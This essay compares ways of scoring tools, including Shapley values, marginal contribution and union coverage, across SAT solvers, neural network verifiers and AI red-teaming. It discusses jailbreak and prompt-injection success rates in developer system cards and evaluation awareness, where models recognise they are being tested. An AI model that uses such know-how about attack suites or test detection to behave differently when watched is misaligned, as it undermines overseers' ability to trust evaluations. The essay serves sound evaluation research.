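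Averaging over orders sounds laborious, but for union coverage there is a shortcut, which follows from additivity. The union is a sum over cases, each worth one point if any tool solves it. So it is enough to work out the Shapley value for a single case and add up the results. On a single case, the whole point goes to whichever successful tool joins first, because the later ones find the case already solved. If k tools can solve it, each of them comes before the other k − 1 in exactly 1/k of the orders. Hence

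- Shapley value of i = sum over the cases i solves of [ 1 / number of tools that solve the case ]

Each solved case is worth one point, split equally among the tools that solve it. In the grid, A and A2 split cases 1 to 4, for 2 points each. A, A2 and B split cases 5 and 6, which adds 0.67 points to each tool's score. Only B solves case 7 and only C solves case 8, so each gets the full point.

| Tool | Alone | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
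|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 2.67 |
| A2 | 6 | 0 | 2.67 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Total | 16 | 2 | 8.00 |

This is exactly the rule for the 2005 solution purse, with one point instead of 1,000. The series purse is also a Shapley value, where a portfolio's score is the number of series in which it solves at least one formula.

Only the speed purse departs from the pattern. Suppose two solvers need 9 and 99 seconds on a formula with a time limit of 1,200 seconds. Their speed factors are 120 and 12, so they would split the speed purse 91% to 9%. If the portfolio's score were the speed factor of its fastest member, the Shapley value would split the first 12 units equally and give the other 108 to the faster solver, so the shares would be 95% and 5%. Fréchette and colleagues instead gave each solved formula one point plus a speed bonus so small that all the bonuses together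 would always be worth less than one more solved formula.

They were therefore recommending that SAT competitions use the Shapley value as a scoring function, which is very close to a rule that the entrants had abandoned in 2009. Their theoretical argument was much better than the one the rule's inventors had offered, but the practical complaints from 2009 still applied.

### What changed in the 2014 results

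Fréchette and colleagues recalculated the results of four past competitions. In the 2014 random track, a simple case, ten solvers tried 225 formulas. Dimetheus came first by every measure. It solved 115 formulas, including 16 that no other entrant solved, and had a Shapley value of 32.5. The runner-up, BalancedZ, solved 101 and had a Shapley value of 18.1, so dimetheus's relative lead was much larger when credit depended on what the other solvers could do. The ten Shapley values add up to about 135, the number of formulas that at least one solver solved.

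The crafted track had 33 solvers and 300 formulas, and the measures ranked different solvers first. glueSplit_clasp solved the most formulas, 208, including two that no other solver did. SparrowToRiss solved 206, but at least one other solver could also solve each of them, so its marginal contribution was practically zero. It still had the highest Shapley value, 12.5 against 11.9, because it solved many formulas that only a few others could.

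The 2005 organisers had this situation in mind when they compared two solvers out of 40 with 30 out of 40. Marginal contribution can't distinguish SparrowToRiss from a solver that solves only the easy formulas, and most of the 33 entrants had marginal contributions at or near zero. Still, the lead in Shapley value was about two thirds of a point, less than the value of one formula that only one solver can solve. A slightly different selection of formulas could have reversed it, so the exact order deserves little weight.

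Other differences are too large to explain that way. In the 2013 application track, a solver called minipure ranked third from last of 28 by formulas solved (156) but second by Shapley value (17.5). Other solvers also solved all but one of those formulas. In the 2014 application track, ntusatbreak solved 205 formulas and a version of Lingeling solved 228, but their Shapley values were almost identical at 12.15. Solving 23 more formulas gave Lingeling no overall advantage because ntusatbreak tended to solve formulas that fewer other solvers could.

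The crafted track also contained two near-identical solvers, Riss and Riss.1. Each solved 172 formulas and had a marginal contribution of 0 and a Shapley value of 6.9. An organiser who looked only at the marginal contributions might drop both. The Shapley values suggest keeping at least one, but they don't show whether the second adds anything once the first is included. Fréchette and colleagues warn that their measure is not an automatic method for choosing a portfolio, and researchers who have since applied it to neural network verifiers face the same limit.

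Computing these values by brute force would have been impractical, because 33 solvers can form about 8.6 billion portfolios. Fréchette and colleagues proved that when the portfolio's score on each case is the best score of any member, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of solvers and cases. If each result is just a success or a failure, a person can compute the values by counting the ticks in each column of the results table. An assessor who already has the table therefore needs no new experiments.

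### Credit over time

The first tool to find a kind of failure will usually attract imitators, and each imitator takes a share of its credit. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, who had originally proposed scoring algorithms by their Shapley value, concluded in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (2018) that this measure is unfair to older algorithms that advanced the field and were later overtaken. When a newer solver modestly improves on an older one, each gets roughly half of what it would have earned without the other, and the newer one gets slightly more.

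Their remedy is the temporal Shapley value, which averages only over the orders in which every tool from an earlier year joins before any tool from a later year. Within a year, all orders count equally. For union coverage, this means that the tools that solved a case in the first year it was solved share its point equally.

Kotthoff and colleagues give an example with three problems. Algorithm 1 solves the first two, algorithm 2 only the first, algorithm 3 only the second, and algorithm 4 only the third. The ordinary Shapley values for algorithms 1 to 4 are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If algorithms 2 and 3 appeared in 2015, algorithm 1 in 2016 and algorithm 4 in 2017, the temporal values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, because algorithms 2 and 3 had already solved both of algorithm 1's problems.

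They then applied the measure to 121 SAT solvers from the competitions of 2007 to 2014. On random formulas, dimetheus ranked first by Shapley value but ninth by the temporal version, because some of the strongest early solvers could already solve many of the formulas it did well on. Two solvers from 2007, March-KS and KCNFS, rose more than any others. In a contest for constraint solvers, LCG-Glucose, a 2016 entrant, dropped from first to 13th under the temporal version, while OR-Tools, a 2014 entrant, rose from sixth to first. The AI Index (2021), Stanford's annual report on the state of AI, included analyses of SAT and theorem proving that also credited individual systems with a share of a group's performance over time.

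If A2 came out a year after the other three attacks, the temporal values would be 5 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for A2, so the copy would earn no credit and take none from the others. Nothing published in a later year can change a tool's temporal score. This addresses part of the 2009 complaint about scores that depend on other entrants, although a copy published in the same year as the original still shares its credit.

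The drawback is that a tool gets no credit for doing alone what previously took several tools. Algorithm 1 in the example scores 0, yet a user who could run only one of the four algorithms would do at least as well with it as with any other. The temporal value suits a funder who wants to reward discoveries, but an assessor choosing attacks for next week has little reason to care which attack came first.

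### Copies and rivals

Most safety tools appear in quick succession, and their authors borrow freely, so it matters how the ordinary Shapley value handles copies. Without A2, the grid's values would be 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Adding A2 raises the combined value of the two versions of A to 5.33 and lowers B's value to 1.67. A's author therefore takes a third of a point from B's author by submitting the same attack twice.

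This distortion is much milder than the one in marginal contribution, where the copy takes A from 4 to 0, but the gain is small only because the grid has so few tools. If m other tools also solve a case, one entry earns 1/(m + 1) of the point, and two copies together earn 2/(m + 2). The author's share rises from a half to two thirds when m is 1, and nearly doubles, from 4.8% to 9.1%, when m is 20.

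Real competitions look more like the second case. In 2014, SparrowToRiss earned about 0.06 points per solved formula, which is the share each solver gets when sixteen solve the same formula. In that year's application track, three versions of Lingeling had Shapley values of 14.1, 12.2 and 12.0. Their total of 38.3 was about three times the value of the best solver outside the family. Each version may well have had merits, but a prize based on the Shapley value would have given their author a strong reason to enter all three.

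Limits on entries help with this. Le Berre and Simon report that in 2005, when the purse was in use, each submitter could enter three solvers in the first stage and only one in the second. A safety assessment that pools tools from several companies would need a similar rule, as well as a way to handle copies by different authors.

Copies can also reverse the ranking of two unrelated tools. In the full grid, B scores 1.67 and C scores 1. If we add two copies of B, three tools share case 7 and five share each of cases 5 and 6, so B's score falls to 0.73. C now ranks above B, although neither tool has changed.

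A tool's contribution depends on the other tools in the collection, so it should change when the collection does. If three attacks do what B does, B is easier to replace than C. This dependence becomes a fault when someone publishes the number as a lasting property of B, or compares it with a number from another assessment that used different tools. The 2009 organisers wanted a figure that anyone could reproduce on their own, which no measure of contribution to the current field can provide.

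### Unusual successes and unsafe systems

Chance is a problem in tests on language models, though mostly not in tests of SAT solvers. All these measures give the most credit for a success that no other tool achieved, and such a success is also the most likely to be an accident. Suppose an assessor enters the same attack twice under different names, and it succeeds on each request half the time, independently from run to run. With one try each, both entries will succeed on a quarter of the requests, and only the first will succeed on another quarter. The first entry's marginal contribution will therefore appear to be 25% of the requests, even though the two entries are identical.

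A mistaken judge has a similar effect. When the judge wrongly counts a response as harmful, the attack gains a fifth of a point by Shapley value if four other attacks really broke the request, and a full point if none did. SAT competitions can give many points for results that only one solver achieves because a program checks the answer or the proof. An assessor who wants to reward rare successes on a chatbot should probably repeat those runs and have a person read the responses first.

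These scores also don't measure how safe the system is. In the worst case, where every tool broke all ten requests, each tool's marginal contribution would be 0 because the other tools broke the same requests. The contributions would also be 0 in the best case, where no tool broke any request.

The Shapley values distinguish those two cases because they add up to the size of the union, but a single tool's value can still move the wrong way. Suppose the developer of the system in the grid finds a defence that stops A and A2 completely and leaves B and C unaffected. The number of requests that get through falls from eight to four. B is now the only tool that succeeds on cases 5 and 6, so its Shapley value rises from 1.67 to 3. B's builders could truthfully report their best score yet even though the system has become harder to break.

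## The case for reporting each method separately

Attack A in the small grid breaks six of the ten requests whether or not anyone runs the other attacks. The union and the contribution scores depend on which other attacks were run.

The more important argument for separate results is that a combined result is hard to interpret. Suppose an assessor tries jailbreaks on a list of harmful requests, then hides instructions in web pages, then has an auditing agent look for secret loyalties. These test different things under different conditions. Each result is useful to a reader who knows the conditions, but it is hard to name a question that their average or union would answer.

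### Scores that ignore the other entrants

The SAT Competition organisers had two complaints about the purse: it mixed robustness with originality, and it made a solver's score depend on the other entrants. A scoring rule can avoid one of these faults and still have the other. SV-COMP, an annual competition for programs that look for bugs in software or prove their absence, is an example. Beyer and Strejček (2025), in *SV-COMP 2025*, list three principles for its ranking measure: it should be easy to understand, reproducible and "computable in isolation for one tool". Each tool receives a program and a property, for instance that the program always terminates, and earns points for its answer:

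| Answer | If correct | If incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| The property holds | +2 | −32 |
| The property fails | +1 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can add up these points without looking at another tool's results, so the rule addresses the second complaint but not the first. A tool that proves 16 properties correctly and misses one bug scores 0, the same as a tool that answers "unknown" every time. The organisers call this a "community-agreed score", which seems right, because the penalty of 32 is a judgement about how bad a missed bug is.

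Scoring a tool in isolation also requires knowing the right answers. SV-COMP has a second track for validators, programs that check the evidence a verifier supplies for its answer. The organisers can't check thousands of these pieces of evidence by hand, so they let the validators vote, which makes each validator's score depend on the others' answers. For one format of evidence that a bug exists, the vote left 59% of 125,214 items undecided. Beyer and Strejček apply the isolation principle only to the verification track.

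Like the validators, safety assessors often have no answer key for judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful or whether a new model has a hidden goal. If they settle disputed replies by a majority vote of several judges, or accept one auditing agent's finding only when another agent confirms it, the results they report separately also depend on each other.

### What an attack success rate is an estimate of

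*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues against combining results carelessly. It begins with an invented experiment in which one jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. Those figures describe only what happened in that experiment. Anyone who concludes that the first jailbreak is better is generalising to requests that nobody tried and assuming that this success rate is a good measure of "better".

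The same two steps occur in medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. A larger trial would make it safer to generalise to other patients, but it wouldn't settle whether three-year survival is the right measure, because the drug might have terrible side effects. It would also be misleading to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming papers make this kind of comparison quite often, for example between a single attempt and the best of several hundred.

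To prevent this, they ask researchers to write down the quantity that an experiment is meant to estimate. It depends on a threat model, which has three parts:

- Success criteria, s: a rule for whether a response to a given request really is unwanted behaviour.
- A goal distribution, 𝒟: the population of harmful requests that attackers might make, and how likely each one is.
- Conditions, C: what the attacker knows and may do, such as whether they can practise on the target system or only on a different one.

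Take the simplest case, in which the attacker sends each request P to the system L once and unaltered. The quantity of interest is then

- α = probability, for a request P drawn from 𝒟, that s(L(P), P) = 1

Nobody can observe α directly. The experimenter has a finite list D of n requests and a judge J, which stands in for s, and calculates

- attack success rate = (1/n) × sum over P in D of J(L(P), P)

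For a jailbreak that rewrites the request, L(P) becomes L(τ(P)), where τ is the rewriting. If there are several tries, the experimenter also needs a rule for combining their results, such as counting a request as broken when any try succeeds. A different rule gives a different α, even when the attack and the requests stay the same.

Two success rates are then comparable if the two αs are themselves worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a good measurement of its own α (measurement validity). Confidence intervals help with neither condition, because they account for chance variation and not systematic error.

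The choice of requests alone can make an evaluation invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests that an earlier jailbreak study had treated as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. A model that answers most of these requests may be safe. The judge that scores the responses can also be wrong, and its errors may differ between systems.

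Accurate measurement isn't enough if the criterion is bad. A researcher could define unwanted behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this definition without mistakes, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

This framework allows an assessor to report the union of several attacks if they face the same requests under the same success criteria and the attacker we are worried about could use any of them. The union then estimates a valid α, the probability that at least one of those attacks succeeds on a request drawn from 𝒟. The conditions describe an attacker with several methods instead of one. Pooling is harder to justify when the goals or the criteria differ. An assessor who pools coding tasks with web pages needs to say how often attackers try each, and usually doesn't know. So the argument for separate reporting is strong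 for tests of different kinds, and fairly weak for five jailbreaks on one list of requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt much red-teaming from their argument, because a single transcript in which a model gives dangerous help proves that the failure exists and is valuable without a rate. They recommend that researchers who want comparable rates define what is being measured, make sure the quantities are comparable, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack where it might differ. A list of success rates alone does none of this, so reporting each method separately supports comparisons only if researchers publish a description of the test with every number.

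### What developers publish

The prompt-injection chapter in Anthropic's card of September 2026 comes fairly close to that. It gives results for five tests of Claude Fable 5.1, with the number of cases and attempts for each. These are the figures without the extra detectors:

| Test | Cases | Attempts per case | Success per attempt | Success over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from public contests | 37 | up to 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
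| Shade, coding | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 cases |
| Stronger Shade, coding | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 cases |
| Shade, operating a computer by its screen | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 cases |
| Web browsing | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 cases |

The mean of the five rates per attempt is about 14%, which isn't close to any test's result. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in test conditions. Gray Swan took the contest attacks from a fixed collection, but it trained both coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Anthropic calls this sort of test "deliberately permissive", because real attackers seldom know the exact deployment they are attacking, and making many attempts would increase their risk of detection. The browser attacks came from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

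The card also shows that a rate can mislead when reported without its conditions. When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack, the product can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% attack success rate is therefore a reasonable figure for the product in that test, but it almost entirely measures the older model.

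The chapter has no combined figure for the two coding attackers, such as the number of scenarios that at least one of them broke, and no results for individual scenarios.

In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports scores by kind of harm instead of by attack. On challenging prompts about nonviolent illicit behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.997 and the older GPT-5.3 Instant 0.934, where higher is better. For violent illicit behaviour, the scores were 0.959 and 0.901. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare these figures with those in earlier system cards, because the policies, graders and datasets change. In the framework's terms, s, J and D may all have changed. The table includes several older models, so readers can make some comparisons without the earlier cards.

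OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests across a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This pooled figure could hide a serious weakness. If the set consisted of ten evaluations of equal size, 91.5% could mean that nine jailbreaks never work and one works 85% of the time, or that all ten work 8.5% of the time. A developer would want to respond to these two cases quite differently, and could distinguish them immediately if the rates were reported separately.

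Even one rate from one method can be hard to interpret. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge scored transcripts from 1 to 10 on whether the model's internal state showed this recognition shaping a choice. The judge gave 43% of the transcripts a score of 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, objects that confusing wording and incomplete results leave the prevalence unclear, and that the card gives little or no information about how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to trust the rest of the audit less, or by how much.

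Companies still have a lot of freedom in what they disclose. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management initiatives were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to write some practices into law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of rules about safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will identify and manage severe risks. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. A published framework is useful for learning what a company intends to do about risk, but anyone who wants to know how two attacks overlapped needs the test results.

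### What a list of rates leaves out

If several tools run on the same cases, their separate success rates put limits on the union:

- largest single rate ≤ union ≤ sum of the rates, or 100% if the sum is larger

Two attacks that each succeed on 50% of requests may together break anything from 50% to 100% of them.

The limits are sometimes tight enough to be useful. With the detectors on, the first Shade attacker broke 18 of the 40 coding scenarios for Fable 5.1 and the stronger one broke 36, so together they broke between 36 and 40. The stronger attacker therefore missed at most four scenarios that the first one broke, though the separate counts can't show whether it missed any. This matters because Anthropic plans to make the stronger attacker its main coding test. The limits are much looser for two attacks that broke 18 and 20 scenarios, which together could have broken anywhere from 20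 to 38.

A long table also makes it easy to pick a favourite number. In the stronger coding test with detectors on, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate per attempt of any model, 12.80% against 15.76% for Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking enabled, and Anthropic points this out. Counting scenarios instead, Sonnet 5 did better by 35 to 36. That difference is tiny, but other rows disagree by much more. Without detectors, these were the two models' rates per attempt, again with thinking enabled:

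| Test | Fable 5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shade, coding | 9.26% | 0.3% |
| Stronger Shade, coding | 56.87% | 19.47% |
| Shade, operating a computer by its screen | 0.07% | 2.25% |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0.28% |

Selected results can support a preference for either model. Three of these rows favor Sonnet 5, while the remaining one favors Fable 5.1, as do the contest attacks, on which it was the most robust Claude model so far. The card's executive summary mentions only the contest result when it describes robustness to prompt injection. The other figures, including the unflattering ones, are in the body of the card, which many readers will never reach.

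Solver researchers had the same difficulty. Before the 2009 vote, the SAT Competition organisers recalculated the 2007 results under ten scoring schemes. On one set of formulas, Minisat came first by number solved and TTS came first under purse scoring. A version of SATzilla came first under some schemes that added the logarithms of the running times and penalised each unsolved formula. Raising the penalty factor from 1,000 to 10,000 put Minisat back in first place. Three solvers could each have claimed to be the best on the same evidence, so it mattered that the entrants chose the rule before the next competition. A developer could similarly announce, before any testing, which results will appear in the summary.

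### Publishing the table itself

Much of the dispute over the three kinds of score would be less urgent if assessors published the whole results table. Readers can calculate the individual scores, the union, the marginal contributions and the Shapley values from the table, but they can't reconstruct the table from those scores. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a bad comparison afterwards unless somebody logged the data in great detail. The existing logs were insufficient for their own case study, so they had to run new experiments.

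An assessment of AI companies shows some of what publishing detailed scores makes possible. Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, and published a score with reasons for each company on each criterion. The best company scored 34% overall and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which could not have been calculated from the twelve totals alone. This hypothetical company is the equivalent of the virtual best solver. Readers who disagree with a grade can also read the reasons for it and substitute their own grade.

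The table for the two coding tests of Fable 5.1 would have only 160 cells, covering two attackers, each with and without detectors, on 40 scenarios. Each cell would hold a number of successes from 0 to 200. The table would show the exact overlap and how the successes were distributed. Without detectors, the first attacker succeeded in about 740 of 8,000 attempts and broke 31 scenarios at least once. Those successes could have been spread evenly, with about 24 in each of the 31 scenarios, or concentrated, with nearly 180 in each of four scenarios and one in each of the other 27. In the second case, fixing four weaknesses would remove almost all the successes.

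Anthropic could also publish the evaluation-awareness score for each transcript next to the misbehaviour scores. Readers could then check whether the model behaved better when it seemed to know it was being tested. They couldn't be sure that awareness was the cause, since the transcripts would differ in other ways too.

Still, publishing everything would not let readers calculate every combined score. Of the five tests in Anthropic's chapter, only the two coding tests used the same cases. The rest would be separate blocks in the table with blank cells between them, so readers could not tell, for example, how the contest attacks would have done on the browser cases.

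The most obvious drawback of disclosure is that criminals can use a working attack, often against more than the system the assessor tested. Gray Swan chose its contest attacks partly because they worked on several models, and the browser attacks written against Opus 4.7 still succeeded against newer models that lacked extra safeguards. Waiting to publish an attack until the model has a successor therefore gives limited protection. The wait might also be short, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared only ten weeks after the card for version 5.1.

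Contamination is a slower problem. Developers train models partly on public internet text, so a published test case may end up in the next model's training data. A good result on that case could then reflect familiarity with the test instead of better behaviour. Anthropic says that its models never see the 110 browser environments during training, which would be much harder to ensure if the environments were public.

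Companies also have their own reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a deletion protects the public or the company. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted and includes a section on the scope of the redactions. In an earlier risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic says it will ask internal and external reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. Such a review could let a few outsiders examine a full results table, though everyone else would have to trust them.

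Most of the danger lies in the text of the attacks and cases, and none of the scores requires that text. A developer could publish the grid with labels such as "attack 3" and "case 17", and readers could still compute the union and every tool's contribution. An attacker would learn little beyond what they could already learn from the separate success rates. But some checks require the text. Chouldechova and colleagues discovered by reading the requests that some "harmful" ones were about dating apps, and checking a judge's verdict means reading the response. Reviewers with access to the text would therefore have to check whether the ticks in an anonymous grid are correct.

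## How the three scores compare on neural network verifiers

Researchers have calculated all three kinds of score for neural network verifiers from the same results. These tools answer narrow questions about networks much smaller than the chatbots in the earlier examples, but each question has a definite answer, which makes it easier to see how much of a tool's rank comes from the scoring rule.

### What a verifier does with one case

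The most common question is whether a small change to an image can alter how a network classifies it. A case consists of a network, an image x and a radius ε, which is the most that any pixel may change. The verifier tries to prove that

- for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, the network gives x′ the same label as x

There are too many such images to test one by one, so the verifier works with whole regions of them. Suppose the network classifies a digit as a 3. The margin is the score for 3 minus the highest score for any other digit. The verifier calculates a lower and an upper limit on the margin across the region. If the lower limit is above zero, the network classifies every image in the region as a 3, which proves the property.

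The limits are usually rough, because exact ones take too long to calculate. They might be −0.2 and 1.5, which is inconclusive because the lower limit is below zero. The verifier then splits the problem in two and calculates tighter limits for each half, perhaps 0.1 to 1.5 and 0.05 to 0.9. Both lower limits are now above zero, so the proof is complete. Researchers call this method branch and bound. Many verifiers also run an attack on the network, and if the attack finds an image in the region with a different label, they return that image as a counterexample.

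The number of pieces can grow very quickly, so a verifier often runs out of time or memory and gives no answer. A case counts as "solved" whether it ends in a proof or a counterexample, even though a counterexample is bad news for the developer. High union coverage for verifiers therefore means that few questions about the system remain open, whereas for attacks it means that the system has many known failures.

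### Eight verifiers on the same cases

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) made the fullest comparison in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They ran eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per classifier and an hour for each attempt. They left every tool on its default settings, as an ordinary user probably would. Forty-one of the classifiers read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and 38 recognise small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Five verifiers run on ordinary processors (CPUs), and three use graphics chips (GPUs), which cost more to rent. In the main experiment ε was 0.012, or about three of the 255 steps between black and white.

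Most of the cases involve ReLU networks, whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. These are the results of the CPU verifiers on 2,500 such cases from MNIST:

| Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Relative | Shapley value | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 0.16 | 618 | 0.32 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 0.17 | 600 | 0.31 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 0.19 | 312 | 0.16 |
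| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 0.25 | 265 | 0.14 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 0.22 | 118 | 0.06 |

Each verifier's relative score is its score divided by the total for all five. The Shapley values add up to 1,913, the number of cases that at least one verifier solved.

Marginal contribution almost exactly reverses the ranking. VeriNet solved five times as many cases as BaBSB, but the portfolio would lose fewer cases without VeriNet than without BaBSB. This is because VeriNet and nnenum mostly solve the same cases. When König and colleagues gave each of them half an hour, the pair solved 1,817 cases, only 18 more than VeriNet solved alone in a full hour. BaBSB failed on most cases, but it solved 23 that none of the other four solved.

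The reversal looks smaller in absolute numbers, since BaBSB leads VeriNet by seven cases out of 2,500. The relative marginal contributions are shares of the 103 cases that exactly one verifier solved, so the figures 0.22 and 0.16 do not reflect the other 95% of solved cases.

Some of the differences also have little to do with the quality of the methods. Neurify stopped with an error on 1,000 of the MNIST cases, apparently because it can't read images in the format those networks use. It still had the largest marginal contribution. Someone who wants a better portfolio might do well to make Neurify read that format before writing a new verifier.

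On CIFAR-10, Neurify solved the most cases, 915 of 2,500, and also had the largest share of the marginal contribution, 0.75, because it solved 119 of the 158 cases that only one verifier solved. VeriNet solved 841 cases and had a share of 0.20. Each CPU tool hit an error on at least 1,400 attempts, usually because it couldn't handle the network. The GPU tools solved 2,364 of the same 2,500 cases, so most of the cases the CPU tools missed were solvable.

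The results for all four groups of ReLU cases, with 2,500 cases in each, have a common pattern:

| Group | Best single tool | Solved by at least one | Solved by exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five CPU tools | VeriNet, 1,799 | 1,913 | 103 |
| CIFAR-10, five CPU tools | Neurify, 915 | 972 | 158 |
| MNIST, three GPU tools | β-CROWN, 2,247 | 2,308 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, three GPU tools | BaDNB, 2,332 | 2,364 | 277 |

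König and colleagues conclude that the best verifiers strongly complement each other. That seems right across the groups, since each group has a different best verifier. Within a group, though, the union is at most 4.6 percentage points above the best single verifier. As with AutoAttack, the main benefit of the portfolio is that users don't have to guess in advance which tool will do best.

### Which scores survive a change of cases

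The same experiment also covered eight other radii, from 0.004 to 0.04. This shows how much each score depends on the choice of cases. For the CPU tools on MNIST ReLU networks, the relative scores were:

| Verifier | Marginal, ε = 0.012 | Marginal, all nine radii | Shapley, ε = 0.012 | Shapley, all nine radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| nnenum | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
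| Marabou | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Neurify | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BaBSB | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Across all nine radii rather than the single one, BaBSB's advantage over VeriNet disappears, and Marabou gains the most because it does comparatively well at large radii. Among the GPU tools on MNIST, MN-BaB's share of the marginal contribution falls from 0.69 to 0.27 and BaDNB's rises from 0.31 to 0.71, but their Shapley values stay the same to two decimal places. Dropping VeriNet after the main experiment because of its low marginal contribution would probably have been a mistake.

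Marginal contribution is unstable here because it depends on a few unusual cases. The original 0.69 and 0.31 were shares of 26 cases. Shapley values are steadier because they draw on every solved case, but they add little to the plain counts. In all four groups at ε = 0.012, they rank the verifiers in the same order as the number of cases solved. They are still useful for dividing credit, but the counts are enough for an assessor who only wants a ranking.

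A verifier's score also depends on what counts as success. Across all eight verifiers and nine radii, VeriNet had 0.24 of the marginal contribution on MNIST ReLU networks. When König and colleagues counted only proofs, its share fell to zero and Marabou's rose from 0.44 to 0.61. VeriNet's distinctive successes were counterexamples, so its value depends on whether the assessor needs more proofs or more counterexamples.

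### A perfect score for five cases

Some image classifiers use max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value from each small patch. Marabou was the only CPU tool in the study that could process these networks. It solved 5 of 400 MNIST cases and scored 1.00 on both relative marginal contribution and relative Shapley value.

The scores were calculated correctly. If only one tool solves anything, its relative score is its own contribution divided by itself, which is 1 whether it solved five cases or all 400. VeriNet got the same two perfect scores on networks with a different kind of unit, Tanh, where it solved 556 of 600 cases. A reader would have seen immediately from the absolute contributions, 5 and 556, that one kind of network was almost entirely unverified.

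Marabou's relative marginal contribution of 1.00 meant little, because it dropped to zero when König and colleagues compared all the tools together, including the GPU tools. The GPU tools solved 128 of the 400 max-pooling cases, and no tool solved the other 272. Among the GPU tools alone, β-CROWN had a relative marginal contribution of 1.00, which came from 12 cases.

The comparison of CPU and GPU tools uses a time limit 46.9 times shorter for the GPU tools, to reflect the difference in rental prices. The Shapley values reported for this comparison seem to be wrong. VeriNet solved 1,799 MNIST ReLU cases and would come first in one of every eight orders in which the tools could join the portfolio, so its Shapley value must be at least 1,799/8, or about 225. That is 9% of all 2,500 cases, but its relative value in the joint table is 0.03. The marginal contributions don't have this problem.

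### Scaling every benchmark to its winner

The field's annual contest, VNN-COMP, uses a different kind of relative score. Its cases come in sets called benchmarks, most of which concern one application, such as aircraft collision avoidance or malware detection. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give these points for each case:

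- correct proof or valid counterexample: 10
- wrong answer: −150
- no answer: 0

One wrong answer therefore cancels 15 correct ones, a penalty close to SV-COMP's for a missed bug. On a benchmark about safe control systems, the tool CORA answered 11 of 12 cases correctly and the other incorrectly. That gave it 110 − 150 = −40 points, which the organisers counted as zero.

They then rescale the points on each benchmark:

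- benchmark score = 100 × (tool's points / highest points of any tool)

A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores. Suppose a benchmark has 100 cases, and the best tool solves two and the runner-up solves one. They earn 20 and 10 points, so their benchmark scores are 100 and 50. On a second benchmark of the same size, the best tool solves all 100 cases and the runner-up solves 50, and their scores are again 100 and 50. These scores don't show that the best tool left 98 cases unsolved on the first benchmark.

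The lowest success rate for a top-scoring tool on any 2025 benchmark was on a set of small vision transformers, where α,β-CROWN, a verifier built partly on β-CROWN, solved 125 of 200 cases and scored 100. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 cases and was the only tool with any results, so it would have scored 100 even if it had solved only one.

The sum can mislead in the same way. In one of the two official sets of results, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600.0 on the 16 main benchmarks, the highest total possible, but it left 124 of the 2,699 cases unsolved. Those included 71 of the 200 cases in a benchmark based on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes.

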